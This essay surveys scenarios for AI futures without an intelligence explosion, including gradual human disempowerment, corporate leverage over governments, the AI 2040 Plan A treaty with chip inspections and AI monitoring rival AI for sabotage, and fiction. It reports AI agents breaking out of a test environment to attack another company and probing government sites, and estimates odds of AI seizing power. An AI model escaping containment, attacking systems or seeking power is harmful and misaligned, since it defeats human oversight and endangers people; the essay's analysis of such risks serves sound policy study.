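Office workers keep their jobs at first. Firms struggle to tell which employees have important knowledge, and mass dismissals provoke online campaigns and a few assassinations, so most stop hiring instead. Their remaining staff approve AI decisions for a few hours a day and spend the rest of the time chatting or looking at their phones. Then robots take over physical work. The 40 million humanoid robots that manufacturers ship in 2033 do the work of about 80 million people. By 2040, the world's robots can do the work of 4.5 trillion people, and factories produce over a thousand times as much as in 2025.

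Governments respond differently. The United States gives ordinary citizens local licences to sell robot services so that they can own small businesses, but social and economic life soon revolves around the few families with valuable assets. Europeans live on payments from a patronage system that nobody can understand without AI. The Chinese Communist Party commits itself to permanently maintaining a population of at least a billion Han Chinese, with a decent standard of living and under its permanent control. India, Bangladesh and Brazil ban AI and robots. North Korea's rulers, who no longer need workers or soldiers, let much of the population starve.

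By 2040, people still formally own the companies and head the governments, but AI systems make nearly all the decisions. The owners see their wealth rising and have no reason to interfere with something they no longer understand. In some places, people probably couldn't dismantle the AI bureaucracies even if they tried. Most Americans are reasonably well off, and no machine has rebelled. This future still fails the test of survivability, because people have lost control of their affairs and have no evident way to regain it.

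### A comfortable world that nobody wants to change

In the second narrative, which ends in 2035, machine intelligence reaches a ceiling. By 2027, AI can do the great majority of office jobs, but about 4 percent of people are still more intelligent than the best models. Making the models much smarter would take more computing power than anyone can supply, so even fully automated AI research would achieve little. Nobody really solves alignment, but no system can take over.

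American unemployment reaches 25 percent by the end of 2029, while the economy grows by 20 percent a year. After protests and several rounds of emergency payments, the government introduces a basic income of $1,000 a month. A small group of politicians and technology executives holds power. The state keeps its monopoly on nuclear weapons and fighter aircraft, and the executives have little reason to attempt a coup because they already get most of what they want.

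Their most powerful product is a social network on which AI creates videos and artificial friends for each user. Before the 2028 election, the network sells one candidate extremely effective personalised advertising. A court orders it to offer both sides the same access, but its chief executive ignores the ruling. By 2035, a third of Americans still nominally have jobs, perhaps a fifth of those do any real work, and most people spend their days on the network. The birth rate is falling towards 0.1 children per woman, which would make each generation about a twentieth the size of the last.

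People in this narrative have a better chance of reversing course than in the first. The state still commands the most powerful weapons, the most intelligent people can outthink any machine, and power is no more concentrated than in the worst periods of history. But hardly anyone wants to change anything. One reader objected that this can't last, because communities that keep having children, for example for religious reasons, would make up a growing share of the population.

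A ceiling on AI just below the level of the cleverest people is harder to believe in. METR's measurements up to November 2026 show that AI is weak at tasks requiring judgement, but they don't suggest that it will stop improving at that level.

### Companies that governments can't refuse

The American state remains stronger than the AI companies in both of those narratives, but in Big AI, a scenario by Özcan and colleagues, the companies become more powerful than the state. AI agents carry out projects lasting several weeks but need human oversight and can't do original research. At first they speed up AI development by about half, which is not enough for an intelligence explosion. The leading companies then focus on keeping customers rather than on improving capability, and by mid-2027 three American firms control about 85 percent of the world market for advanced AI.

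In one ending, The Agent Economy, AI agents do about 40 percent of America's cognitive work by 2029. Unemployment and inequality rise, and some businesses attract customers by promising to limit their use of AI.

In the other ending, Silicon Blackmail, the European Union tries to restrict the use of data for training AI, and the three companies warn that they may have to withdraw from Europe. Large European firms can no longer operate without AI, so the EU gives in after months of negotiation. The companies then make the same threat to American states that want to test hiring and lending systems for bias, while states with looser rules gain investment. Elections and civil liberties continue, but politicians avoid laws that might lead the companies to withdraw.

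Silicon Blackmail looks like the easiest of these futures to reverse, because the threat works only on governments that act separately and have no substitute for the American companies' AI. According to the scenario, European AI is 12 to 18 months behind the American leaders in early 2026. Switching to systems that far behind would be expensive, but a government that could do it at short notice would have much less to fear. The companies would also lose their European revenue if they carried out the threat. But their leverage grows each year as customers forget how to work without their systems.

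### How the losses could become permanent

These stories show people losing jobs, political influence and control of their attention, but they don't fully explain why these losses would add up to a permanent loss of control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation.

The argument begins with why economies, cultures and states serve people at all. One reason is that they depend on people. An employer has to pay enough to keep its workers. A government that relies on income tax needs citizens healthy and educated enough to earn an income, and a ruler needs soldiers who will obey. Laws and good intentions matter too, but they are easier to uphold when the people they protect can strike, withhold taxes or refuse to shoot.

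AI gradually removes this need for people, even if nobody intends it to. A firm replaces its staff because a competitor has already done so, and a ministry automates its case work because the queues are too long. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, describes Kulveit and colleagues' argument that as people become less central to these systems, they become less able to keep the systems in line with human values.

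Jedlička (2026), a critic of the argument, summarises how it applies to three systems in *Why do we need social singularity?* In the economy, AI replaces workers and then takes over economic decisions. In culture, AI produces a flood of content and may exploit human weaknesses to hold people's attention. In politics, an AI-run bureaucracy governs effectively, but citizens no longer have a real say.

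The connections between the three systems make the loss hard to reverse. Today, one system can often correct another. Voters can tax a company that has become too powerful, and journalists can expose a corrupt government. But if AI companies provide most of the state's revenue and AI also shapes what voters believe, a government has less reason to restrain the companies and voters are less likely to demand it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) quotes Kulveit and colleagues on the end result, in which people are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

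This can happen without any AI deceiving or disobeying anyone. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* also discusses the work of the philosopher Adam Bales, who distinguishes three ways in which AI could disempower people. It could rule over them (domination), undermine their power to get what they want (incapacitation), or play the key role in determining humanity's future in their place (disenfranchisement). The Americans in the 2040 narrative are disenfranchised, although nobody dominates them and they lack little.

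Paul Christiano described a similar process earlier, in *What failure looks like* (2019). In the first of his two stories, AI makes society much better at pursuing goals it can measure than goals it can't. A police force, for example, might reduce reported crime without making anyone safer. The figures keep improving while people gradually lose the ability to see what is going wrong or to correct it. In the second story, some AI systems come to seek influence for themselves, and people lose control more suddenly. Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on such systems.

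The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) distinguishes more generally between decisive and accumulative existential risk. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, like a machine takeover, while an accumulative one builds up from smaller harms. In her example, as Jedlička describes it, manipulation, attacks on digital and biological security, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights slowly weaken a society's resilience. These harms eventually converge and set off a chain of events that ends in irreversible collapse.

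Kasirzadeh's scenario and that of Kulveit and colleagues are both gradual, but their warning signs differ. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, society would suffer more and more breakdowns. In the one described by Kulveit and colleagues, services might become more reliable every year, so a government that watched only for breakdowns would see nothing wrong.

### Ownership, votes and loyal machines

People can keep power after the economy stops needing their work. Pensioners, for example, no longer work, but many own property, and politicians compete for their votes. Supporting humanity would take only a tiny share of an economy a thousand times larger than today's. One reader of the 2040 narrative argued that human values would survive even fierce competition because preserving them would take very few resources.

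This is a serious objection, but pensioners are a favourable case because the judges, police officers and soldiers who protect their rights are also people, most of whom expect to grow old. Ownership also protects only those who own something, and in the 2040 narrative most people own no valuable assets. Those who do can't follow what their companies are doing.

Votes and laws protect people better if they are strong before people stop being needed. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it has remained one, although the state could now rely less on its taxpayers. Rulers in some other oil states have used oil income to avoid answering to their citizens. Norway's example is encouraging but limited, because its government still depends on Norwegian officials and soldiers, whom AI could also replace. It does suggest that people should secure guarantees early. A constitutional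 right to an income, for example, will be easier to win while the government still needs workers.

Aligned AI might also help people defend their interests. An assistant loyal to its user could read every new bill, warn of an unfair contract and find thousands of other people with the same complaint. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* proposes a framework in which humanity keeps control of the things it cares about even without direct control over AI systems. On this view, people wouldn't need to understand everything AI does for them, much as a client doesn't need to understand everything a good lawyer does.

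In the 2040 narrative, a thousand people give instructions to a thousand AI systems, and every system obeys, but competition determines which instructions gain influence. An owner who reinvests all profits in more robots outgrows one who spends them on people. AI systems' loyalty to their individual users can't solve this problem, because each assistant would be right to warn its user against falling behind.

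Loyal assistants could still help people agree on common rules that limit the competition, but only if ordinary people had assistants nearly as capable as those of governments and large companies. In Transformation Economy, the models that people can run themselves are 18 months behind the best ones. For models they cannot run themselves, most users depend on two companies whose power they might want to limit.

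### Whether people would accept it

Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, doubts that any society would accept disempowerment without resistance. He argues that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, includes only feedback that worsens disempowerment and neglects the resistance that could slow or reverse it. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Many of the workers AI displaces will be highly skilled and may be better at organising. He sees early signs of resistance in hunger strikes, attempts to corrupt training data, and American screenwriters' campaign for rules on AI use.

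He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union's welfare systems might absorb job losses better than America's, and the Chinese Communist Party might slow down AI wherever it threatened social order. Within a country, people whose livelihoods depend on AI could form a bloc of "AI-loyalists" against those who have lost work or independence. Such conflicts might begin before the technology arrives. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which the expectation of superhuman AI provokes reactions strong enough to redirect its development.

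The critique is convincing about how events would unfold but less so about how they would end. Jedlička offers mechanisms and historical analogies, which he acknowledges are not a predictive model. He also notes that machine-breakers often had little lasting effect, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out.

The more detailed futures also include backlash. Transformation Economy has mass protests. In the 2040 narrative, the EU requires companies to keep people involved in many tasks, and American voters get their robot licences. In the narrative with the social network, protesters get a basic income. In all of these futures, people win money or nominal jobs, but not lasting control over decisions. These concessions may also calm the public during the years when protest would be most effective.

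Backlash is most likely to make these futures safer if it comes early and demands control over AI as well as compensation for lost work. Early on, employers still need the workers who might strike, and governments still need police officers willing to break up a strike. A movement can then demand that officials keep real authority over AI systems, or that no company becomes impossible to replace. A country that slows automation on its own may fall behind its rivals, so the movement would probably also need to press for treaties.

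If people turn against AI only after it has replaced most workers and much of the security forces, they have little labor or cooperation left to withhold. People who can no longer strike are more likely to turn to sabotage or assassination, which would give governments a reason for more surveillance. In Jedlička's reading, Kulveit and colleagues assume that security forces with AI could hold off a revolution. Jedlička accepts that a failed uprising might strengthen the existing order and perhaps permanently set a society's path.

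Unfortunately, the backlash may well come late. *Who's in Charge?* predicts that people will first compete with teams of humans and AI, and only later with AI that works alone. Someone who loses a job to a colleague with better AI tools may blame the colleague, who has good reason to support AI. The two may not see their common interest until the colleague loses their job too.

### What has to stay in human hands

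*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts a loss of control as permanent when people no longer have any realistic means of restoring their influence. Delegation alone doesn't qualify, because people delegate decisions all the time and keep ways to change the goals, the rules or the person in charge. Humanity could hand over nearly all its work and most of its decisions without permanently losing control, provided it could take them back.

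Control over the use of force is the most important part of that ability, since whoever has it can override a court or an election. Soldiers and police officers can refuse an unlawful order. If robots replace them and obey a single office, the law has to provide another check, for example by requiring several independent people to authorise the robots' use. The rulers in the 2040 narrative could let their people starve because they didn't need the cooperation of anyone who opposed it.

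Elected governments must also be able to change what AI systems are told to do and to replace the companies that run them. To do this, they need a working substitute, even a slower or older one, as the EU's defeat in Silicon Blackmail shows. Citizens need a right to an income, because people can't easily oppose a company or ruler whose favour they depend on.

Finally, enough people have to understand the work to take it back from AI. This could be the first requirement to fail. In Transformation Economy, firms still want experienced experts, but in many sectors they have almost stopped hiring beginners. As the experts retired, fewer people would be able to take the work back, even if no law had changed and no AI had refused an order.

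*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control may decline so subtly that no one notices before people have ceded authority. It also reports that Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to look for the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically compromised.

Governments could look for such a threshold by testing whether they can still overrule AI and work without it. A ministry could work without its main AI supplier for a week each year, or reverse a sample of AI decisions and check whether the reversals took effect. If it failed either test, it would know which people to train and which contracts to change while it still could. Counting how often managers override AI won't reveal the threshold, because they would also intervene less if the systems were getting better.

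## Futures in which governments hold AI back

Vinge's objection to a ban on AI is that someone else will get there first. A ban can answer this objection only if rivals can check on one another. *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, is the most detailed attempt so far to work out how they could do that.

Plan A is a scenario from the AI Futures Project, the small American nonprofit behind *AI 2027*. It is a recommendation, whereas *AI 2027* was a forecast. A verified deal between the United States and China bans runaway self-improvement, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The six authors wrote it as a year-by-year story because they think most policy proposals turn out to be unworkable once somebody tries to describe in detail how they would succeed. The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026)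 that the scenario assumes the American government makes only good decisions, while other countries follow their own interests and cheat if it benefits them.

### How the deal works

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) recounts the AI 2040 scenario, drawing on its text and supplements. In 2029, after an election dominated by AI, a new American president proposes to end the AI race, and China accepts. Both governments fear mass unemployment and AI that nobody controls. China is also behind, so it would gain from an enforced agreement that kept the two countries level.

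The deal controls chips because they are the hardest part of AI to hide. Anyone can copy software across a border in seconds, but training a leading model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, in data centres that satellites can see. A handful of factories make these chips, and a single Dutch company makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced ones.

Governments spend the first year counting AI chips. Companies that have bought more than about $100 million worth declare their purchases and sales, and within a year the count covers holdings worth as little as $18 million. Each side sends inspectors to the other's data centres. About 1 percent of the chips sold can't be traced at first. Satellite images later reveal half of these, and governments offer cash and amnesty in exchange for the rest. Meanwhile, all new training stops. Companies can keep running existing models for customers,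 but each side installs devices in the other's data centres that show whether anyone is training a new one. Most other countries join by the end of the year.

Research resumes in 2030 under new rules. Nobody may let AI automate AI research at full speed. Companies may train more capable models in monitored data centres, up to a ceiling that the United States and China raise together. They must publish nearly everything about how they train these models, though customers' conversations stay private. *Total research transparency would be nice* calls this openness the members' main way of deciding what to regulate. Outsiders can warn of a dangerous method, and a company would struggle to hide a secret loyalty in its models. Competitors can also copy the leaders, so dozens of companies in many countries catch up. Each government still regulates its own companies.

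The rules steer progress towards larger training runs and away from better algorithms. A government can switch off a data centre, but nobody can recall an algorithm once it has leaked.

Checking all this would be fairly cheap, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, director of the AI Futures Project. The first devices would cost a few billion dollars, and monitoring would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the price of each new data centre. Alexander thinks engineers would need one to two years to get the technology ready.

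A country that breaks the deal loses the chips it has gained under it. The United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, each within easy reach of the other's armed forces. If the deal collapsed, the Americans would move to seize the data centres in Canada, and China would destroy its chips there to keep them out of American hands. In Mongolia, China would move to seize the data centres and the United States would destroy its chips. Each side could also hold a switch that disables the other's new chips. This "mutually assured compute destruction" is supposed to return both countries to the computing power they had before the deal, without killing anyone.

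### How the delay ends

A future in which governments delay an intelligence explosion is non-singular only while the delay lasts, and this delay is meant to be temporary. In 2035, when AI equals the top human experts in every field, governments stop raising the limit on AI capability. The AI systems work in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and AI from rival companies monitors them for signs of sabotage. Much of their work is alignment research. If alignment remains unsolved, the pause can continue indefinitely.

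In the story, they do solve it. In 2040, regulators begin to loosen the limits, people hand so many institutions over to AI that they could no longer shut it down, and AI begins to advance carefully toward superintelligence. Alexander describes an arrangement in which human leaders still make day-to-day policy, but AI has the final say over things like nuclear weapons, so that it could refuse an order from someone attempting a coup. He adds that the explosion follows so soon after the handover mainly for the sake of the story, and that if the AI systems needed until 2100 to be sure of their methods, people should give them that long.

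Even in this good ending, people lose the ability to reverse their decisions, which is what keeps more gradual futures survivable. *AI 2040 Plan A* accepts this because it expects people to know by then that the AI systems want what people want. But in the online discussion of the plan, one author conceded that making AI competent enough in philosophy may be very difficult, and wished they had thought about it more carefully. If people were wrong about the AI systems' goals, nobody could correct the mistake after the handover.

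### How fast the slowed world changes

Under Plan A, AI progress is slower than in an intelligence explosion but still faster than anything people have lived through. Real economic output grows by about 50 percent in 2032, compared with normal American growth of around 3 percent a year. AI and robots do a fifth of all work by value in 2032 and 85 percent in 2035. Governments eventually cap growth at one doubling a year. They also have to keep growth roughly even between countries, because if America grew by 150 percent a year and China by 100 percent, the ratio of the American economy to the Chinese would increase ninefold within a decade.

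In the version Hamamoto read in October 2026, the share of Americans in paid work falls from 52 percent in 2033 to 17 percent in 2038. The interview with Kokotajlo gives 8 percent for 2036–37 and growth of about 85 percent for 2032–33. The figures differ partly because the authors keep revising the scenario. They say they are unsure of the exact numbers and confident only that AI will transform the economy.

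Americans live on a "citizen's dividend", which the government pays from fees for chips and robots. It starts at $45,000 per adult in 2032 and reaches about $1 million in 2035. People outside the United States receive an average of $1,200 and $9,000 in the same years. The paper calls this a concession to political reality, but it leaves more than nine tenths of humanity with far less protection if they lose their jobs.

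James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute doubts that 50 percent growth in one year is realistic, and points out that even 50 percent over five years would be extraordinary for a rich country. thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, also finds the projections too optimistic but thinks the plan would still work if growth were slower. The inspections would work even in a stagnant economy. It is less clear that political support would last, because large dividends are a main reason voters might tolerate losing their jobs and governments might stay in the deal.

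### The alternatives and their odds

The authors compare Plan A with several other courses that the United States might take in 2029. Eli Lifland, one of the six, estimated how each would turn out, and five of them gave odds that it would actually happen:

| Plan | What America does | Years from automated coding to AI that could seize power | AI doesn't seize power | Great future | Authors' odds of the plan happening |
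|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | agrees a verified slowdown with China | 6 | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B | sabotages Chinese AI and spends the extra time on safety | 2 to 3 | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+ | slows its own companies by regulation | 1.5 | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C | relies on the leading company to slow down | 1.1 | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D | races | 1 | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |
| S | seeks an indefinite worldwide halt | – | – | – | counted under "other" |

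The interview gives slightly higher odds, 5 to 20 percent, for "Plan A (or something like it)". Lifland has little confidence in his precise figures but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. Taken at face value, the table's figures imply a 1 to 6 percent chance that the world adopts Plan A and also reaches a great future.

Even Plan A would be very dangerous by its authors' individual estimates, which range from a 19 to a 30 percent chance that AI seizes power under it. Kokotajlo, who cites a roughly 15 percent chance of total catastrophe, compares the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone. He recommends it only because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

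All five authors consider Plan D the most likely, since it requires no decision to change course. Under Plan B, the president merges the leading American laboratories into a single project, and cyberattacks on China escalate to physical sabotage. This risks war and leaves one person in control of the most powerful AI. Plan C fails because the leading company can pause for only a few months before its rivals catch up. Two of the authors put the chance of AI seizing power under Plan C at about 70 percent, but Ryan Greenblatt puts it at about 20 percent. Anyone who shares Greenblatt's estimate has much less reason to accept the drawbacks of a treaty.

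Plan S is the most serious alternative to Plan A. Governments ban the training of more powerful models and research into better algorithms. Existing models keep running, and people can use about twice as much AI because chips once used for training now serve customers. Secret projects start in many places, but AI research becomes as disreputable as human cloning, and progress slows at least tenfold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a similar halt as policy. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the number of calculations in a training run, track chips and outlaw dangerous research, while leaving today's safe applications available.

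*AI 2040 Plan A* is sympathetic to Plan S and says it might even be better. It decides against Plan S because it expects a halt to collapse within a decade or so, after which the race would resume with little new knowledge about alignment. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* also objects that a longer pause gives a secret project more time to build superintelligence.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) disagrees. He expects people who use AI to work on alignment to settle on wrong answers, because the right answer may be that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like current methods, and they won't want to hear it. He still sees some value in attempting Plan A, because it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S.

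Plan S more plausibly counts as a non-singular future, since it sets no date for a handover. Life under it would still change a great deal. Kokotajlo thinks that if AI stopped improving today, people would keep finding uses for existing models, and the next twenty years would bring a transformation comparable to the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a similar transformation without a ban.

### What could break the deal

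Plan A restricts large computers but publishes ideas, so it is vulnerable to an algorithm that needs little computing power. Suppose a university group found a way to train dangerous AI on a few hundred chips. Its method would be public, and inspectors couldn't find every machine able to run it. Alexander concedes that governments that don't trust each other couldn't make deals at that point. Plan A is meant to postpone that point by favouring large training runs, and a company that has to publish its discoveries also has less to gain from making them.

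There is some evidence that small laboratories couldn't use most new algorithms anyway. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. In small training runs, switching to the transformer helped as much as using about 6 times the computing power, and in runs a hundred times larger it helped as much as using 28 times the computing power. But researchers discovered these methods while they were getting more chips every year, and they might look for different methods if their supply stopped growing. The human brain runs on about 20 watts and learns language from far fewer words than any leading model, so learning can clearly be much more efficient, though nobody knows how hard it would be to reproduce the brain's efficiency.

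A secret national project would start with the chips that inspectors had missed. The scenario puts these at no more than about 1 percent of the world's AI computing power, while Alexander puts them at 1.5 percent. He reports the scenario team's calculation that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. It could copy all the published research, so its main constraint would be a shortage of chips.

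The open projects would pull further ahead every year. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, estimates that total computing power under the deal would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. A hidden stock that started at 1 percent of the total would shrink to 0.01 percent by 2033, unless the cheating country also had a secret chip factory. In Plan S, chip production would probably grow more slowly, so the same hidden stock would remain a greater threat.

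Davidson points out that this growth makes a political collapse much more dangerous. He compares Plan A to delaying a fire while building a city out of dry tinder. If the deal failed in 2033, both countries could resume the race with a hundred times as much computing power, enough to run far more automated researchers and experiments at once. Plan A proposes destroying the chips built since the deal to address this.

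This answer is fairly convincing early on, but the threat later becomes harder to carry out. By 2035, the new chips would make up over 99 percent of all computing power, in an economy where machines do 85 percent of the work. Destroying them would leave the world with the chips it had in 2029, but not the economy, because people would have lost their old jobs and many of their skills. As in Cold War deterrence, each government would know that the other was reluctant to ruin itself, and might gamble on a small violation.

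The deal would also have to last longer than many arms agreements have. Alexander mentions the nuclear deal with Iran, which lasted barely two years, and the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades before Russia suspended the last one in 2023. He treats these precedents as a reason to finish within a decade or two. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan contains no decision procedures. Such procedures would matter most when one government thought a new model was safe enough to raise the ceiling and the other did not.

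The host countries could also refuse. One critic quoted by thezvi can't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres on the grounds that America could easily attack them. thezvi thinks voters might agree if the economic benefits were large enough.

Finally, those who enforce the deal could abuse it. The United States and China would jointly control the supply of the most important product in the world, and Alexander describes other countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". The deal relies on openness and competition to prevent abuse. There would be no single world regulator, everyone could see which values a company trains into its AI, and customers could choose among dozens of similar models. These safeguards would work well against a chief executive who wanted to manipulate an election, but less well against the two governments acting together, because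 a small country that discovered an abuse would have no chips of its own and no vote that counted. Plan S would also give governments a great deal of power, because they would have to police research as well as data centres.

### Tool AI and d/acc

Other proposals depend less on a treaty between two great powers. The Foresight Institute, an American nonprofit that promotes beneficial technology, has described two pathways to 2035, called Tool AI and d/acc. In the Tool AI pathway, societies develop powerful systems that help people with particular tasks, but they avoid building general agents that pursue goals on their own. These systems resemble Drexler's bounded services, except that here societies choose the limit deliberately.

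The term d/acc, short for decentralised, defensive acceleration, comes from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. On this pathway, people speed up technologies that protect them, such as secure software and early detection of new diseases, and spread control of AI among many groups so that none can dominate the rest.

Nothing in the technology of Tool AI stops a competitor from building general agents. A firm can often turn a capable model into an agent by adding software that lets it plan, use other programs and check its own results. As with Drexler's services, fierce rivals would keep to the limit only if they could check on one another, which would require inspections much like those in Plan A. Inspectors who see how a company trains its models can tell whether it is teaching them to work alone for weeks, but they can't see what a customer later builds around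 a model, because Plan A keeps that private.

Supporters of the d/acc pathway want a society strong enough to withstand whatever somebody builds, so the pathway doesn't depend on stopping the competitor. Kokotajlo thinks defenders with more money and better AI can handle most attacks by criminals and small groups, but he makes an exception for engineered diseases, where a single attacker might be enough. Defence is also unlikely to hold against a competitor whose AI improves far faster than everyone else's.

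Decentralisation alone isn't enough either. Open Frontier, the British scenario in which anyone can download powerful models, is decentralised but dangerous because attackers outpace defenders. Defences need to be in place before the capabilities they have to resist become widespread. A country can start building these defences without an agreement, and they would remain useful if a treaty later failed. d/acc is therefore better seen as a way to make a delay safer than as a way to cause one.

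### The pauses and agreements of 2026

AI companies began to hold back on their own in 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July and attacked the company Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI paused part of its trial-and-error training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused training in its riskier environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). After another incident in September, OpenAI stopped training its latest models until it was confident of additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*,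 citing the Wall Street Journal.

These pauses show that companies will give up some time and money after a serious scare. But each company decided for itself when to stop and restart, and its rivals didn't have to stop too.

Some people inside the industry want governments to change that. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to control the speed of automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: independent evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step. OpenAI promised to do the same, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow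 pace of AI development*. Embedded evaluators could give outsiders some of the knowledge Plan A's openness is supposed to provide, but they have no power to stop a training run.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary, nobody can enforce it in court, and it doesn't limit how capable AI may become or how fast. A few days earlier, Trump had said that America was "not going to be putting on brakes".

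The agreement with China is closer in form to Plan A. On 25 September, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on superintelligence, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding during a crisis, but it doesn't show either government what the other is training.

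Some signs suggest that China might go further. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's warning that reckless competition between countries would cause an obvious but neglected disaster. It also notes that Xi agreed in 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons. Such statements are easy to make, though, and China has other aims. An analyst at Shanghai's AI conference in July 2026 told Fortune (2026) that China would not let America have a monopoly on AI, and interpreted Xi's speech there as an offer of partnership to developing countries. A government with that ambition might welcome a deal that enforced parity with America, but it would resist any deal that made its current disadvantage permanent.

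As of early October 2026, governments had agreed to none of the measures that Plan A requires in its first year. Neither country had to declare its chips to the other or admit the other's inspectors, and no treaty limited training. Plan A schedules these steps for 2029, so the world isn't behind yet. But Kokotajlo's own forecast gives about even odds that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, before those steps are due.

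The AI Futures Project now thinks the United States might do better to regulate its own companies first. In August it suggested several rules, such as reserving perhaps 70 percent of computing power for outside customers, or allowing companies to automate AI research only with models at least nine months old. It argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which learn from American models and leaked methods. This would hold only while China remained behind. Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that leading laboratories use around half their computing power for AI research and development, and recommended cutting this to about 10 percent. Congress could pass such a limit without China's consent, and the inspectors who enforced it would gain experience needed for a later treaty.

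## How fiction imagines powerful technology without a singularity

Novelists can't write convincingly from inside a mind far superior to their own, which gives them a reason to hold AI back that has little to do with safety. Vinge ran into this problem in the 1960s, after publishing "Bookworm, Run!", a story about a chimpanzee made much smarter by a link to a computer. When he proposed a sequel about a human with the same link, John W. Campbell, editor of the magazine *Analog*, replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it.

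In his 1993 essay, Vinge described the singularity as a point where "our old models must be discarded". Those models would include a novelist's understanding of what people want and how they deceive each other. Authors can still describe superhuman minds from the outside, as older writers described gods. The critic Damien Broderick (2012) compares such minds to the angels in Rainer Maria Rilke's poetry, whose embrace would kill us. Authors can also follow people as they turn into something else, as Charles Stross did with three generations of one family in *Accelerando* (2005). Vinge admired that book but called the task "nearly impossible".

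The other solution is to prevent the explosion, or at least keep it out of the story. Vinge thought many writers of hard science fiction, which tries to respect science, felt they had to address the singularity, if only to explain its absence. Three of his own novels do this in different ways: *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999) and *Rainbows End* (2006). Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965) and Neal Stephenson's *The Diamond Age* (1995) use other obstacles, as do two shorter works, Marc Stiegler's "The Gentle Seduction" (1989) and Ted Chiang's "The Lifecycle of Software Objects" (2010).

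| Work | Technology | What stops it from running away | Main threat | What saves people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Fire Upon the Deep* | faster-than-light ships, superhuman minds | physical law | a hostile superintelligence | a device that moves the physical limits |
| *A Deepness in the Sky* | slower starships, dust-sized sensors | software never becomes intelligent | enslavement, repeated collapse | revolt, and traders who preserve knowledge |
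| "The Lifecycle of Software Objects" | digital beings that learn to talk | each mind needs years of upbringing | exploitation of the digital beings | a few devoted owners |
| *Dune* | starships, nuclear weapons, selective breeding | a religious ban on thinking machines | feudal war, dependence on one drug | deterrence, until it fails |
| *The Diamond Age* | machines that build almost anything from atoms | central control of the supply | tiny weapons, inequality, revolt | defensive machines, one girl's education |
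| *Rainbows End* | wearable computers, advanced biology | surveillance and locked hardware | cheap mass weapons, mind control | security services, amateurs and luck |
| "The Gentle Seduction" | medical nanotechnology, links between brains and computers | people adopt it at their own pace | haste and fear | caution |

### Limits that nobody chose

In Vernor Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep*, how intelligent a machine can become depends on where it is in the galaxy. Earth lies in the Slow Zone, where nothing travels faster than light and no machine can surpass human intelligence. Farther from the galactic centre, in the Beyond, ships can travel faster than light and automation is much cleverer. The Transcend, farther out still, is home to superhuman minds called Powers. This geography lets Vinge put people and Powers in the same story, because the Powers can't function properly where people live.

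In Vinge's novel, human researchers at the edge of the Transcend wake a hostile superintelligence from an ancient archive, and it takes over whole civilisations. A few survivors escape with a countermeasure, which eventually pushes the Slow Zone outward until the superintelligence can no longer function. The wave also engulfs many innocent civilisations, whose ships and economies depend on machines that no longer work.

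Nothing in known physics works like Vinge's zones. The closest real counterpart is probably Ord's minimum generation time, which limits how fast AI can improve but not how intelligent it can become. The zones offer much better protection, because even a more ambitious or less scrupulous rival can't break a law of nature.

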